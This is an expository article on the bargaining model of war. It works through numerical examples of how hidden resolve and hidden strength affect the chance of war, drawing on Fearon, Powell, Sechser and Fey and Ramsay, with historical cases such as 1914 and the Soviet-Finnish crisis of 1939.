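# Bargaining when strength is visible and resolve is hidden

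## Strength, resolve and private information in the bargaining model of war

The bargaining model of war is a family of game-theoretic models, mostly from the study of international relations, that treat war as a failed negotiation. Two parties want the same thing and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it, which harms both. The models are used to explain when parties who reason well about their own interests will fight anyway, which depends largely on what each knows about the other. The two most important unknowns are strength, meaning who would probably win, and resolve, meaning how much each side would bear in order to win. *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a review of this literature, lists uncertainty of this kind as one of the two major causes of destructive conflict, along with the difficulty of making binding promises.

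### Why fighting is a puzzle

Most of this work goes back to *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon started from the fact that wars are costly and yet keep happening. He argued that whatever outcome a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. Many historians thought leaders wanted most wars because they judged the likely gains worth the costs, but Fearon objected that a worthwhile gamble can still be worse than a deal. So anyone who wants to explain a war between rational parties has to explain why they failed to reach such a deal.

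Several familiar explanations fail this test, including anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. Anarchy explains why nobody stops a state from attacking, but not why the state would choose a method in which both sides lose something. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), calls this "the inefficiency puzzle of war" and explains that because fighting destroys part of the pie, some division of the whole pie would have given each side more than it can expect from a fight.

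Fearon illustrates the point with two people bargaining over $100. Either can stop bargaining and fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30, such as $31 and $69. He adds that economists of law had encountered the same problem in lawsuits, where two litigants pay for a trial they could have avoided by settling.

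### The bargaining range

In the general version, A and B bargain over a prize worth 1. A settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Their costs of fighting are cA and cB, so A's expected payoff from fighting is p − cA and B's is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers a settlement when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or equivalently when x is less than p + cB. Both conditions hold for every x between p − cA and p + cB, and this interval is called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB (less if either end falls outside 0 to 1), so it exists whenever fighting costs anything, however lopsided the fight would be.

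If p = 0.6, cA = 0.1 and cB = 0.2, A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting and B expects 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. These are their reservation values, the smallest shares they would accept rather than fight. They sum to 0.7 because fighting would destroy the other 0.3. A settlement can therefore give A any share between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.65, for instance, each side gets 0.15 more than it would by fighting.

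Where in the range the parties settle depends on how they bargain. Suppose A knows all the numbers and can issue an ultimatum, a single take-it-or-leave-it demand with a fight if B refuses. A then demands 0.8, which B is just willing to accept, and there is no fight. Powell has the other side make the offer, and with the numbers used here B would offer A 0.5 and keep the rest. Either way, the side that makes the offer gets everything saved by avoiding a fight.

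Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability p, even if the parties disagree about it. Second, neither party likes risk for its own sake; a dislike of risk only widens the range. Third, the parties can divide the prize finely enough to land inside the range. The third assumption looks the weakest, since some prizes, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon replies that side payments or links to other issues can usually make a dispute divisible, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. He adds that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among themselves. Powell goes further and argues that even when a prize is truly indivisible, there are agreements that both sides prefer to war, but the parties lack a way to hold each other to them.

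### What strength and resolve mean in the model

Capability is the means a party could use in a fight, such as forces, skills or computing power. Strength is how effective those means are against a particular opponent, represented in the model by p. Resolve is willingness to fight, which is higher in the model when the cost of fighting is lower relative to the value of the prize.

Because cB is a relative cost, the model does not distinguish between caring a lot about the prize and suffering little in the fight. If the prize is worth v to B and fighting costs B k, in the same units, B will fight over a demand x when (1 − p)v − k is greater than (1 − x)v. Dividing both sides by v gives 1 − p − k/v greater than 1 − x, which is the earlier condition with cB = k/v. If k is 10 and v is 50, cB is 0.2. Doubling v to 100 or halving k to 5 lowers cB to 0.1, so B's choice between accepting and fighting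 is the same in both cases. Fey and Ramsay make this point in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011) to explain why modellers use uncertainty about costs to stand for uncertainty about resolve. As Fearon notes, it also means that two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs in this sense, even if a war would do little damage.

Strength and resolve move the range in different ways.

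| Case | Least A would accept | Most B would concede |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (p = 0.6, cA = 0.1, cB = 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| A is stronger (p = 0.7) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A is more resolved (cA = 0.05) | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| B is more resolved (cB = 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

A change in p shifts the whole range without changing its width. A change in one party's cost moves only that party's end, and greater resolve on either side narrows the range. Fey and Ramsay also stress that A's payoff from a fight falls if B turns out to be stronger than A thought, but stays the same if B turns out to be more resolved.

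Not everyone accepts this thin notion of resolve. Joshua Kertzer of Harvard, in *Resolve in International Politics*, objects to rational-choice work that equates resolve with utility, and defines it instead as firmness or steadfastness of purpose. In his account, it depends on the stakes and on a person's traits, such as self-control and attitudes to risk and honour. The model can represent some of these traits as a higher or lower cost of fighting. *Policy bargaining and militarized conflict* (2017) adds a third unknown to the usual two, namely which policy a side wants. In the cases above, A always wants more of the prize and B always wants to give up less. When that is in doubt, some standard results no longer hold, and war may be impossible to avoid.

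### Private information and types

So far both parties have known every number. Private information is something that one party knows about itself and the other does not. Game theorists handle it by listing the possible versions of a party, which they call types. B might be an irresolute type with cB = 0.2 or a resolute type with cB = 0.05. B knows its own type, but A knows only the two possibilities and how likely each one is.

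A strategy in such a game is a plan that covers every type, so B's strategy includes what an irresolute B would do and what a resolute B would do. The parties are in a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium when no type of either party could do better by changing its plan, given the other side's plan and its own beliefs about whom it is facing. If B does something that a resolute type would do more often than an irresolute one, A should raise its estimate of the probability that B is resolute. An equilibrium can include fighting even when no one has made a mistake in reasoning, because A's plan can be the best one available given what A knows and still go wrong against the type of B that A meets.

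### Blainey's thesis and Fearon's reply

Before these models existed, the best-known claim about information and war came from the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who wrote that wars "usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Typically, each side expected to win. Simon & Schuster, which published an updated edition of his book *The Causes of War*, dates the claim to 1973 and says it came from a study of more than 200 years of conflict.

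Such a disagreement can block a deal in the model. If the costs stay at 0.1 and 0.2, but A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 while B puts A's chance at 0.5, then A will take no less than 0.8 and B will concede no more than 0.7, so no deal is possible. The bargaining range vanishes when A's estimate of p exceeds B's by more than cA + cB, which is 0.3 here.

Fearon first asks how rational parties could disagree so badly. Nationalist feeling or the complexity of war could explain the disagreement, but in neither case would the parties be fully rational. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. The remaining explanation is private information, since each side knows things about its own forces, plans or allies that the other does not. Even then, each side should distrust its own estimate, because it knows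 the other has seen evidence it has not.

His second point, that two sides can agree completely about strength and still go to war, matters more here. Suppose both know that p is 0.6, and A believes that B is probably irresolute. A demands 0.8, accepting some risk of refusal because a larger demand gets A more if B gives in. But B is resolute, with cB = 0.05, so fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 to B, and B would concede at most 0.65. Giving in to A's demand would leave B with only 0.2, so B fights. War gives A an expected 0.5, so both sides would have been better off with a settlement that gave A between 0.5 and 0.65.

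How much this weakens Blainey's thesis depends on what he meant by strength. In another passage he blames "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power", and a Hoover Institution summary of his book lists seven factors, including memories of earlier wars and the ability to sustain a war economically. Those two factors bear on the cost of war at least as much as on the chance of winning. The thesis is wrong if it is a claim about p alone, but on a broader reading it already includes resolve. The narrow reading is the useful one for asking what happens when strength becomes visible, because resolve can stay hidden even when p is known.

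Scholars also dispute whether disagreement over strength can cause a rational war. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that it cannot, using models in which either side can secure peace by choosing to negotiate. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), answered that nobody can impose peace on an opponent who prefers to fight. In their model, one side makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. War breaks out only when that side offers little because it is confident enough that its opponent is weak, and the opponent is in fact strong. Their objection to the earlier models seems right, but their result is narrower than their title suggests because only one side has private information.

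### Why ignorance is not enough

If A's problem is that it does not know B's costs, it is puzzling that A does not simply ask, since both would gain from avoiding the fight. Fearon raised this puzzle about 1914, when German leaders could have asked Russia and Britain what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia, and a believable answer might have prevented the war.

B wants favorable terms as well as peace, which gives it a reason to overstate its resolve. Suppose A asks B for its cost of war and plans to believe the answer. A resolute B will say 0.05, and A will demand 0.65. An irresolute B will say the same, because that answer leaves it with 0.35 instead of 0.2, so A learns nothing. Private information therefore explains war only together with an incentive to misrepresent it. A can learn more from a costly signal, one that an irresolute B would lose too much by copying, than from a claim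 that either type can make freely. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Parties can also have reasons to understate their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces on both sides. On Fearon's reading, Japan would have liked Russia to know the true balance of strength, but Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of their army, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

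Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, points out that soldiers and leaders have often found credible ways to reveal their strength without giving up much. In 1887, for example, during difficult negotiations with Russia, Bismarck let the Russian ambassador see a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. It is harder to imagine a document that would prove how much a country is prepared to suffer. NSI's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk by Kertzer, notes that resolve is not directly observable and that the other side's breaking point is hard to work out.

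Commitment problems are a separate cause of war. A party that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now even when neither side is hiding anything. Visible strength does not remove this cause, and Fearon observes that such wars happen partly because both sides agree on how the balance of power is shifting.

That leaves the informational cause. Suppose both parties can see that p is 0.6. A then knows that B's limit is above 0.6, but how far above depends only on B's resolve, which B still has reason to exaggerate. Once strength is visible, do parties stop bluffing, bluff less, or bluff about resolve instead? Do they fight less often as a result?

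## Choosing a demand when strength is known and resolve is not

In the simplest case, A makes an ultimatum, both sides know p, and only B knows cB. Some real crises look like this. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser's game-theoretic account of threats between states, cites George W. Bush's message in 2003 that Saddam Hussein and his sons had 48 hours to leave Iraq. In Fearon's version, A takes part of the prize without asking, and B decides whether to go to war to get it back, which leads to the same calculation.

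Most negotiations allow counteroffers, which an ultimatum rules out. *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* (Fey and Kenkel, 2019) shows that when only one side has private information, a wide range of bargaining procedures still produce the same results as some ultimatum.

### B's answer and A's demand

B accepts any demand x up to p + cB, the upper end of the bargaining range. A knows p but knows only that cB lies between 0 and C, with every value equally likely.

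It helps to write the demand as p + m, where m is the margin A asks for above its chance of winning. B refuses when cB is less than m, which happens with probability m/C. A then gets its payoff from fighting, p − cA. Otherwise it gets p + m. On average A can expect

p + m − (m/C)(m + cA).

The second term, m, is what A would gain over p if B always accepted, and the last term is what A loses through refusals. A larger margin raises both, which creates the risk-return trade-off. A wins more if B accepts, but B is more likely to refuse.

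To find the best margin, suppose A raises m very slightly. It gains that small amount from every type of B that still accepts, and these types make up a share 1 − m/C of the total. It also pushes a few types from accepting to refusing, at a rate of 1/C for each unit of increase. With each of those types A loses m + cA, the difference between an accepted demand of p + m and a fight worth p − cA. A should stop raising its demand when the gain and the loss are equal:

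1 − m/C = (m + cA)/C, which gives m = (C − cA)/2.

A's best demand is therefore p + (C − cA)/2, and the chance of war is (C − cA)/(2C).

As a constructed example, let p be 0.6, C be 0.4 and cA be 0.1. The best margin is 0.15, so A demands 0.75 and gets about 0.656 on average. The chance of war is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. A knowingly takes this risk because any other demand would give it less on average. Every type of B would accept a demand of 0.6, but A would then get only 0.6. Demanding 0.9 would also give A 0.6 on average, because B would refuse three times in four.

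### Why the risk does not depend on strength

The chance of war does not depend on p, A's chance of winning. If p is 0.3, A demands 0.45, and if p is 0.8, it demands 0.95, but the chance of war is 37.5% in both cases. A stronger A demands more, and B is willing to give up more by exactly the same amount because it is more likely to lose a war. A remains uncertain about how far above p B would go to avoid a fight, and seeing p more clearly would not reduce that uncertainty.

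Fearon proves this result for any distribution of costs whose hazard rate never falls, so the costs need not be equally likely. The hazard rate measures how likely B is to refuse a slightly larger demand, given that it would accept the present one. In his general formula, p appears only as part of the margin, x − p, so a change in p changes the demand but not the margin. He also shows that the chance of war is above zero if A's own cost of fighting is small enough.

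Fearon thinks that misjudged resolve is the more common problem. Among the wars people have explained this way, he lists the Korean War twice, since North Korea may have misjudged whether the United States would defend the South, and the United States may have misjudged whether China would defend the North. He adds that leaders in a crisis often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight, but he knew of no clear case in which a leader saw an opponent stand firm and concluded that his own side was less likely to win.

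### Four information conditions compared

The benefit of making strength visible depends on what A knew before. In an extended version of the constructed example, p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and cB anywhere from 0 to 0.4, whatever p is. A's cost is still 0.1. B always knows both p and cB, while A may see both, one or neither. In each case the loss from fighting is the chance of war multiplied by the average of cA + cB in the wars that happen.

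When only resolve is hidden, A demands p + 0.15, and the chance of war is 37.5%. The types that refuse have costs between 0 and 0.15, or 0.075 on average. War therefore destroys 0.1 + 0.075 = 0.175 on average, and the expected loss is 0.375 × 0.175, or about 0.066.

When only strength is hidden, A sees cB, and B refuses if p is less than x − cB. The same reasoning about a small increase applies, but the loss from pushing a type into refusal is now cA + cB, whatever the size of the demand. The best demand is 0.6 for any cB up to 0.3, with a chance of war of (0.3 − cB)/0.4. When cB is above 0.3, A demands 0.3 + cB, which B always accepts. Three quarters of the possible values of cB are below 0.3, and over that range the chance of war falls evenly from 75% to 0, averaging 37.5%. The overall chance of war is therefore 0.75 × 37.5%, or about 28.1%. Multiplying the chance of war by 0.1 + cB and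 averaging over all values of cB gives an expected loss of about 0.056.

**Both hidden.** Let t be the amount by which A's demand exceeds 0.3. B refuses if (p − 0.3) + cB is less than t. Both parts of that sum are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, so the chance of refusal is t²/0.32 as long as t is no more than 0.4. A slight increase in t adds refusals at a rate of t/0.16, and the types that it pushes into refusing have an average cB of t/2. Setting gain equal to loss gives

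1 − t²/0.32 = (t/0.16)(t/2 + 0.1), or t² + 0.1t − 0.16 = 0.

The positive solution is t = 0.353, so A demands about 0.653 and the chance of war is 0.1247/0.32, or about 39.0%. The types that refuse have an average cost of t/3, or 0.118, so the expected loss is 0.390 × 0.218, or about 0.085.

**Neither hidden.** A demands exactly what B would just concede, and there is no war.

| Constructed example: what A cannot see | A's demand | Chance of war | Expected value destroyed |
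|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and resolve | 0.653 | 39.0% | 0.085 |
| Resolve only | p + 0.15 | 37.5% | 0.066 |
| Strength only | 0.6, or 0.3 + cB if cB is above 0.3 | 28.1% on average | 0.056 |
| Neither | p + cB, up to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Making strength visible while resolve stays hidden lowers the chance of war by only 1.5 percentage points, but it reduces the expected loss by more than a fifth because it changes which types of B fight. When A can see p, B refuses only if its costs of fighting are below 0.15. B may also refuse when A cannot see p because it is stronger than A assumed, even if its costs of fighting are high. The average war is therefore less costly when strength is visible.

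When A can see p, its expected payoff rises from about 0.522 to 0.556, while B's falls from about 0.393 to 0.378. Less is destroyed, but B is worse off because A no longer demands too little from weak Bs.

The small drop in the chance of war depends heavily on the range chosen for p. If p could only be between 0.35 and 0.65, the chance of war would be 37.5% whether p was visible or hidden. If p could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the chance of war with both p and resolve hidden would be 62.5%, and seeing p would cut it to about 37%. Visible strength can therefore prevent many wars if A previously had little idea of the balance. It does not reduce the risk from hidden resolve, which is about the same in all three cases.

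### Is hidden resolve more dangerous than hidden strength?

In the table, war is more likely when only resolve is hidden. Leventoğlu (2022), in *Bargaining Power in Crisis Bargaining*, compares hidden resolve with hidden strength when the side without the information can dictate how the bargaining works. She finds the same risk-return trade-off in both cases, but different thresholds for taking the risk.

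Her formulas can be applied to the irresolute and resolute types of B from earlier, with costs of 0.2 and 0.05, when p = 0.6 and cA = 0.1. A can demand 0.65, which both types accept, or 0.8, which leads to a fight worth 0.5 to A if B is resolute. The larger demand is better when the chance that B is resolute is less than

(0.2 − 0.05)/(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.5.

Now suppose that B's cost is known to be 0.2, but A does not know whether its own chance of winning is 0.6 or 0.45. The most B would concede is again either 0.8 or 0.65. But if B refuses the larger demand, A has only a 45% chance of winning the fight and can expect just 0.35. The larger demand is now better only if the chance that B is strong is less than 0.15/(0.15 + 0.1 + 0.2), or one third.

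A is more careful when B's strength is hidden than when only its resolve is, because a refusal then suggests that B will be harder to beat. A resolute B is no harder to beat than any other. Economists call hidden resolve a case of private values, because B's cost of fighting affects only B's payoff from war. They call hidden strength a case of common values, because p affects both sides' payoffs. Leventoğlu adds that it makes no difference whether B knows A's cost of fighting, because that cost does not change what B gets from accepting or refusing.

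But hidden strength can be the greater danger. In the example with a range of types, when only strength is hidden, the chance of war is 75% if B's known cost of fighting is zero, and stays above 37.5% if that cost is below 0.15. When both sides know that B's cost is low, A has little to lose by gambling on B's strength. The table's ranking of the two conditions therefore depends on the costs used to calculate it.

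The zero in the last row also depends on the assumption that two fully informed parties always prefer some deal to a fight. Powell argues that this assumption gives a strange account of some wars. Britain was very uncertain about Hitler's aims for most of the 1930s, but by 1939 it was becoming more confident that he wanted more than it would concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Better information about the opponent made war more likely, which Powell takes as evidence of a commitment problem.

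### Changing the costs and the limits of the demand

When strength is visible and resolve is hidden, the chance of war depends on two numbers, A's cost cA and the highest cost B could have, C. A demands less as its cost rises. If C is 0.4 and cA goes from 0.1 to 0.2, A's margin falls from 0.15 to 0.1 and the chance of war falls to 25%. Once cA reaches 0.4, A asks only for p and there is no war. As cA approaches zero, the chance of war approaches 50%.

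The value destroyed falls much less. At cA = 0.2 it is 0.25 × (0.2 + 0.05), or about 0.063, down from 0.066, because there are a third fewer wars but each one destroys more value. A's cost of war would have to rise a long way to reduce the damage much.

A narrower range of costs means that A knows more about B's resolve. Halving C to 0.2 reduces the chance of war to 25%, and reducing it to 0.1 removes the risk. The position of the range also matters. Suppose that cB is between 0.1 and 0.3, which keeps the average at 0.2, as in the original example. A's best demand is then p + 0.1, which even the most resolute B accepts, so the chance of war is zero. The range from 0 to 0.2 is just as wide but gives a 25% chance of war. A does better with the higher range because it knows that every type of B would give up at least 0.1 to avoid fighting, so it can demand that much without risk. In this example,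 peace is certain once A can rule out the lowest and highest costs, even if it does not know B's exact resolve.

A also cannot demand more than the whole prize, which is worth 1. When p is above 0.85, A would prefer to demand more than that, so it demands everything. B then refuses only if its cost is below 1 − p. At p = 0.9 the chance of war is 25%, and at p = 0.95 it is 12.5%. Very lopsided contests are therefore safer in the model, but only because the size of the prize limits A's demand. If A could add a second prize to the dispute, its margin and the risk could rise again.

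At the other extreme, if p is less than 0.1, A would expect to lose more from fighting than it could win. The ultimatum assumes that A would still carry out its threat, which is hard to believe when B can also see p. The claim that the risk is the same for any p is therefore best limited to middle values of p.

### Sechser's model of coercion

So far, changing p has not changed either side's costs. In practice, a larger army improves the chance of winning and can also do more harm to the enemy and better protect its own side. Sechser includes these effects in a model of a coercer and a target, which correspond to A and B here.

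When A knows B's resolve, greater power gets A a larger concession but does not make A's threats more likely to succeed, because B never refuses. Sechser contrasts this with the usual view in writing on coercion, that power matters mainly at the end of a crisis, when the target decides whether to give in. In his model, power has its effect earlier, because A takes it into account when choosing the demand.

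He then supposes that B may be tough or weak, meaning that its cost of fighting is low or high. A makes the large demand only if the chance that B is tough is less than

(weak type's cost − tough type's cost)/(weak type's cost + A's cost).

This is the same threshold as in the earlier calculation, which gave 0.5 for costs of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1, and p again does not appear in it. But Sechser assumes that a more powerful A has lower costs and raises the costs of both types of B by the same proportion. Each of these changes raises the threshold.

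Suppose A builds up its forces, so that p rises from 0.6 to 0.65, A's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and B's possible costs rise by half to 0.3 and 0.075. The threshold is now 0.225/0.35, or about 0.64. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is tough, it would have made the safe demand of 0.65 before the build-up, and there would have been peace. After the build-up it demands 0.95, with a 60% chance of war. A is better off on average, even though its threats fail more often.

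This result depends heavily on the assumption that B's possible costs rise in proportion, which widens the gap between the two types. If the build-up instead made war very costly for both types, with costs of 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold would fall to about 0.29 and A would take fewer risks. Sechser works out the condition under which his conclusion holds when the ratio changes. Determining which case applies to a given weapon or capability requires evidence from outside the model.

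His evidence is thin. He cites his work with Matthew Fuhrmann, which found that coercers with an advantage in nuclear weapons tend to fail more often, as the model predicts. He also cites a database of 210 coercive episodes between 1918 and 2001. But as he words the finding, threats succeed less often when the *target* has the military advantage, which is the reverse of the model's prediction. The wording may be a slip. In the model, powerful coercers fail more often because they ask for more, so the model does not imply that power is a handicap.

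A second implication is that threats should succeed more often against targets with a reputation for resolve. If A believes that B is probably tough, it makes the small demand, and both types accept it. A historian who later sees B give in might conclude that B was irresolute, when A had asked for less because it thought B was probably tough. Success rates are therefore weak evidence of resolve unless one also knows how much the coercer demanded.

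Sechser also considers the possibility of a second dispute. This gives a weak B a reason to refuse a demand it would otherwise accept, because A will then think B is tough and ask for less next time. With the original costs, p = 0.6, and a second dispute worth half as much as the first in present terms, a weak B will concede at most 0.725 instead of 0.8. A lowers its first demand to that level. The threshold for taking the risk is unchanged, and a tough B still fights. A learns B's type from its response to the first demand, so in the second dispute A can make a demand that B is sure to accept.

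His main historical example is the Soviet Union's attempt in 1939 to get territory and bases from Finland before a possible German attack on Leningrad. Stalin wanted as much as he could get, but also wanted to avoid a war that might distract him from Europe or bring in other powers. He moderated his demands several times, and eventually chose war over the terms Finland offered. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war.

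The case shows the trade-off clearly, but hidden resolve was not the only problem. Stalin also misjudged strength, expecting his army to win easily. Fearon points to a commitment problem too, since the Finns believed that Stalin would use any concession to press for more. Still, the Soviet negotiators knew that they lacked information about Finland's resolve. According to Sechser, they once went over a map, repeatedly asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns understood the purpose of the question and refused to cooperate.

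## What holds under every bargaining procedure

Besides issuing ultimatums, parties in a crisis make counteroffers, call in mediators and break off talks, and no rule settles who goes first. Small changes in the procedure can change the result. In Powell's model, the two sides take turns making offers, and a side cannot go to war in a round in which it makes the offer. Leventoğlu and Tarar removed that restriction in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008) and found equilibria without war, even though one side's costs were still hidden. The 37.5% chance of war in the earlier example might therefore come from the ultimatum rather than from hidden resolve.

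Fey and Ramsay asked what must be true under any bargaining procedure, in every equilibrium of every game that ends in either a settlement or a war. The answer differs sharply depending on whether resolve or strength is hidden.

### How one method can cover every procedure

The method rests on the revelation principle, which the economist Roger Myerson stated in 1979. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a table can list the outcome for each pair of types. If, instead of bargaining, each party reported a type to a clerk who looked up the outcome in this table, every type would do best to report honestly as long as the other side did too. A false report would have the same effect as copying another type's plan in the original game, and in an equilibrium no type gains by doing that.

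Fey and Ramsay illustrate this with a short crisis game. A decides whether to challenge B. If challenged, B gives in or resists, and if B resists, A fights or backs down. Each side's cost of fighting is either low or very high. In one equilibrium, A challenges B whatever its own cost, B resists only if its cost is low, and A then fights only if its cost is low.

| | B reports a low cost | B reports a high cost |
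|---|---|---|
| A reports a low cost | War | B gives in |
| A reports a high cost | A backs down | B gives in |

A high-cost A has no reason to lie here. A false report changes nothing if B is also high-cost, and if B is low-cost, it leads A into a war that is worse for A than backing down.

A negotiation with hundreds of moves reduces to a table of this kind, even if states lie during the crisis. An always-peaceful equilibrium is one whose table has peace in every cell. So if no table with honest reporting has peace in every cell, no procedure can guarantee peace.

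Fey and Ramsay add a second requirement, which they call voluntary agreements. States can back out of an agreement when they learn its exact terms, whereas a party that has signed a contract cannot do so in most economic models. So each side must have some action that leads to either war or a settlement at least as good for it as war, whatever the other side does. An ultimatum meets this requirement because B can refuse and A can demand the whole prize. When a side compares a settlement with war, it uses whatever it has learned during the talks, including what it infers about the other side from the offer.

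### When only resolve is hidden

If both sides know p but neither knows the other's cost of fighting, there is a procedure that can always keep the peace. An arbitrator could propose a share of p for A and 1 − p for B, with war if either refuses. If p is 0.6, A gets 0.6 by accepting and 0.6 − cA by fighting, while B gets 0.4 by accepting and 0.4 − cB by fighting. Neither side prefers war, whatever its cost of fighting, and the arbitrator does not need to know either cost.

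Fey and Ramsay also prove that if costs on both sides can be as low as zero, then in every always-peaceful equilibrium, as in this one, each type of A expects a share of exactly p and each type of B expects exactly 1 − p.

A party's cost of fighting affects it only if there is a fight. If the parties never fight, a resolute A and an irresolute A value any given settlement equally. If the resolute type's behaviour brought it a larger share on average, the irresolute type would copy that behaviour. All types of A must therefore expect the same share, and so must all types of B.

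Second, a type of A with no cost of fighting expects p from a war, so A's common share must be at least p. For the same reason, B's must be at least 1 − p. These two minimums add up to the whole prize, so neither side can get more than its minimum.

Under any procedure, a party can therefore profit from its resolve only if there is some chance of war, and the profit depends on the size of that risk. If a type's cost of fighting falls by a small amount, its expected payoff rises by that amount multiplied by its chance of fighting. In the ultimatum example with p = 0.6, A demanded 0.75. A type of B with no cost of fighting goes to war and gets 0.4, and one with a cost of 0.05 also fights and gets 0.35. Every type with a cost above 0.15 accepts and gets 0.25, so greater resolve brings no benefit among the types that accept.

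More resolute types also run at least as high a risk of war as less resolute ones in every equilibrium. War is less bad for a resolute type, so if an irresolute type is willing to accept a higher risk of war for better terms, a resolute type is too. Jeffrey Banks had proved a stronger version in 1990 for disputes in which only one side has private information. As that side becomes stronger, neither its risk of war nor the value of its settlement falls. When both sides' costs of war are hidden, Fey and Ramsay show that resolute types run at least as much risk and do no worse overall, but not that they get better terms when they settle. These two results don't require the assumption that agreements are voluntary. They appear in models as different as Powell's alternating offers and Fearon's waiting contest, where a resolute side eventually fights and an irresolute one eventually quits.

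### When strength is hidden

Now suppose the costs are known and each side has private information about its own strength. Fey and Ramsay's historical example is the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. After 1967, few doubted that Israel would fight if attacked, but Egypt and Syria did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

As a constructed example, let A's chance of winning be

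p = 0.5 + 0.4(tA − tB),

where tA and tB are the two sides' strengths. Each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the side itself knows it. The chance p can then be anything from 0.1 to 0.9.

The strongest type of A has tA = 1. It doesn't know tB, which is 0.5 on average, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The strongest type of B puts its own chance at 0.7 by the same calculation. The strongest A therefore expects 0.7 − cA from fighting, and the strongest B expects 0.7 − cB.

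In an always-peaceful equilibrium, all types of a side must again expect the same share, since weak types would otherwise copy strong ones. That share must be large enough for the strongest type to accept it rather than fight. The two sides therefore need at least 1.4 − (cA + cB) between them, but the prize is worth only 1, so peace can be certain only if the total cost of fighting, cA + cB, is at least 0.4.

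With the usual costs of 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, the strongest A needs 0.6 and the strongest B needs 0.5. These add up to 1.1, more than the total of 1 available, so no sequence of offers, mediator or exchange of messages can guarantee peace. If B's cost were 0.3, the strongest B would need only 0.4, and a fixed split of 0.6 to 0.4 would satisfy every type.

For other cases, the threshold is the strongest A's expected chance of winning plus the strongest B's, minus 1. Fey and Ramsay show that below this threshold, no procedure with voluntary agreements has an always-peaceful equilibrium. At or above it, at least one procedure does, though many others may still lead to war.

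If the two strongest types met, they would be evenly matched. With tA and tB both equal to 1, p is 0.5, and both would prefer an equal split to a war. Yet each expects 0.7, because its opponent could be any of the weaker types. Announcing its true type would not help, because weaker types would make the same announcement.

An outsider could close the gap with a subsidy. In the example, adding 0.1 to the prize would be enough, but the necessary subsidy rises to 0.4 as the costs of fighting approach zero. Fey and Ramsay note that in some cases the subsidy could be nearly as large as the prize itself.

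### Why the two kinds of uncertainty differ

Hidden resolve is a case of private values, and hidden strength is a case of common values, which Fey and Ramsay call interdependent values.

The difference matters because it affects whether the most demanding types of A and B can both get what they want. When only costs are hidden, these types have no cost of fighting, so A wants p and B wants 1 − p. These demands add up to exactly 1 because both sides assume the same odds. When strength is hidden, the two types assume different odds. Each expects a good chance of winning against an average opponent, so together they can want more than there is to divide.

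Visible strength makes guaranteed peace possible however little the parties know about each other's resolve, although a split based on strength also gives them a reason to arm. Strength does not have to be perfectly visible. If better information reduced the 0.4 in the formula to 0.2, p would lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and the threshold would fall to 0.2, so the usual total cost of 0.3 would be more than enough to make guaranteed peace possible.

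### Peace that is possible but not chosen

The ultimatum example doesn't contradict Fey and Ramsay's propositions, even though war was more likely in it when only resolve was hidden (37.5%) than when only strength was (28.1% on average). The propositions are about what some procedure could achieve, while the example is about what A does when A makes the demand and cares only about its own payoff.

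With p = 0.6, A gains about 0.056 on average by making its best ultimatum instead of proposing the safe split of 0.6 to 0.4. B's average payoff falls from 0.4 to about 0.278. B loses more than twice as much as A gains, and the difference is the average loss from war.

The version with hidden strength can be divided in the same way. There p was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, only B knew it, and A's cost was 0.1. A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting an unknown B, and the strongest B expects 0.7 − cB. Some procedure can therefore guarantee peace if cB is at least 0.1, but A's best ultimatum avoids war for certain only if cB is at least 0.3. Since cB was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, in a quarter of cases no procedure can guarantee peace. In another half, some procedure can, but A prefers to risk war. So even when strength is hidden, many of the wars in the example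 happen because A makes the demand.

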